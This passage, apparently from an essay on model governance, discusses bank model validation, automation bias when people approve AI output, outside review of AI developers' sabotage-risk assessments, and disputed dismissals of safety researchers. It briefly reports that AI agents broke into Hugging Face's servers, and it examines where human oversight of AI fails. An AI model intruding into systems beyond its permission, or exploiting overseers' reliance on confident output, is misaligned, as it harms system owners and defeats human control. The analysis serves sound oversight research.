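Suppose two banks each develop 200 models. At the first bank, 40 are bad and the reviewers stop 30 of them, so 10 of the 170 approved models are bad, or 5.9 percent. At the second, only 10 are bad and the reviewers stop none, so 5 percent of the approved models are bad. An outsider judging the reviewers by these percentages would prefer the second bank's, even though they stopped no bad models.

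Review may also improve models even when reviewers reject none. A developer who expects hard questions may drop a weak model before submitting it, or fix it after an informal conversation. Neither the German nor the American study could observe either response. The studies show that approval did not remove a bias that favoured the bank, but they cannot show how much worse the models would have been without review.

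Automation could make these unseen effects easier to measure, since a bank can store every rejected version and later score it on the same borrowers as the approved one. It might also weaken them, because a person may hesitate to send shoddy work to a senior validator, but software will submit anything that meets its rule.

### Approval by a person who relies on the machine

Many plans for controlling AI end with a person approving its output. In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned this use of a "human in the loop". They suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

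Experiments give good reason to doubt reviewers' independence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still classified only about 46 percent of those scans correctly, compared with about 82 percent when it was right.

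Approving an AI-written validation report is similar to the radiologists' task, because the person sees a confident answer first and has to find a reason to reject it. However, the study was small, no real patient was waiting, and validators have more time per case than radiologists do. In the earlier example, 25 bad versions a year got past both AI reviewers. A validator who resisted bad advice as rarely as the inexperienced radiologists did would stop 5 of them, and one who resisted it at the experts' rate would stop 11 or 12.

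*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader analysis, supports this. It pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Most of the experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's, so the effect's size has probably changed. But as AI improves, more tasks fall into the group where adding a person did not help.

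Approvals also take time. A validator with 1,920 working hours a year could give each of 2,080 retrained versions about 55 minutes, enough to read a test report and question it. A person who had to approve 3,000 of an agent's actions in an eight-hour day would have less than ten seconds for each. That person could be formally accountable yet have no practical chance of noticing a problem.

Making a named executive accountable for an agent's results is sensible because it gives that executive a reason to limit what the agent can do and to pay for proper tests. But the executive can do little if nobody can switch the agent off without stopping the business.

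Where a bank keeps human approval, it can test the approver with planted faults, as it can test an AI reviewer. If an approver stops only 6 of 40 faulty versions that each came with a favourable AI report, the bank knows not to rely on that person's approval. It can also ask approvers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that interventions of this kind reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked them less.

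### Outside reviewers at AI developers

Frontier AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their risk assessments. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model, together with a review by METR. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Such disagreement is especially useful to readers because it shows which of the developer's claims an informed critic does not accept.

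But Claude Opus 4 had been on sale since May. A review published five months after release can improve the next assessment, and perhaps the next model, but it cannot stop the release of the model it examines. The timing was worse in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

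Reviewers have gained more access since the pilot, as METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research showed. But METR still has to trust some of Anthropic's answers, and because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from the study, readers have to trust METR's judgement.

None of these arrangements gave METR the power to withhold approval. Its influence depends on what it is allowed to publish and whether developers want to invite it back. That gives an evaluator reason to be fair and careful, but also to avoid displeasing developers too much. Working unpaid, as METR did on Claude Mythos 5.2, removes one source of pressure, but the developer still controls access.

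### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan reports both sides of the dispute.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not give details of what they had done.

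The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job, and had given him no further details. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI, and took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and urged it to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside OpenAI.

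Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right without seeing the messages at issue, and both accounts could be partly true. A developer needs rules about who may share its secrets, which include security weaknesses that an attacker could use. A researcher could break such a rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know.

The harder problem for effective challenge is that OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. Even if the company acted properly, the remaining staff cannot easily tell what the rule prohibited. Someone deciding whether to mention an awkward result to METR may now leave it out to be safe. If that caution lowers the chance from 70 to 35 percent that employees press an objection, review stops half as many bad models, even though the tests are as good as before.

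### Arrangements that could change the outcome

The usual remedy for weak review is a new reporting line. At JPMorgan, that might have helped the risk managers inside the investment unit, but the model reviewers already belonged to a separate group and still gave way. Under SR 26-2, reviewers should be independent enough to stay objective, but that standard would not have settled whether JPMorgan's reviewers were in a position to say no in January 2012.

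Protection against dismissal is more direct. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) lists reforms that the bank's directors approved after the loss. The board's risk committee would have to agree to the hiring or firing of the chief risk officer and would have a say in that officer's pay. It would also receive more systematic reports on model approval. These reforms help the chief risk officer, but the reviewer who has to refuse a model may be several levels below.

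An AI developer could extend the idea to employees who deal with evaluators. It could agree with the evaluator in advance on what staff may share, let an independent board committee decide disputed cases, and require the committee's consent before dismissing anyone over contact with an evaluator. Such a committee might have approved all three dismissals at OpenAI, but it would have seen the evidence, and the remaining staff would have had better reason to trust the decision.

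At JPMorgan, the most effective change might have been to make a model's approval expire when the unit using it broke a promise. Suppose the approval of 30 January had lapsed automatically after 30 days unless the unit automated its spreadsheets. The old model would have come back around the beginning of March, reported risk would have roughly doubled, and the unit would probably have been over its limit again about three weeks before Drew stopped the trading. Managers could have raised the limit again, so a second rule would be needed. While a unit is over a limit, nobody who answers to that unit may approve a higher limit or a model that reports less risk.

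Outside reviewers seem to work best when they have both access and the power to order changes. JPMorgan's supervisors had legal powers that no AI evaluator has, yet Zeissler and colleagues report that the press stories of April 2012 surprised them. The regulators fined the bank $1.02 billion, but only after the losses. METR has looked closely at AI developers but cannot order a change. The European Central Bank's investigators examined banks' models on site and could back their findings with binding decisions, and the banks' capital requirements changed. Most of the audit proposals for AI developers would improve access first and leave the decision to the company.

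Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's rule that nothing runs without a current validation, software lets a bank keep the previous version of a model in service until a reviewer approves the new one. A reviewer under pressure then no longer has to stop a model that is already on its way into use, an advantage JPMorgan's reviewers lacked. The previous version may not be safe enough to keep in a fast-moving market, so some executive will need an emergency override. If the bank records each override with the reviewer's objection and the later performance of both versions, a few years of records would show how often the reviewers were right when the bank overruled them.
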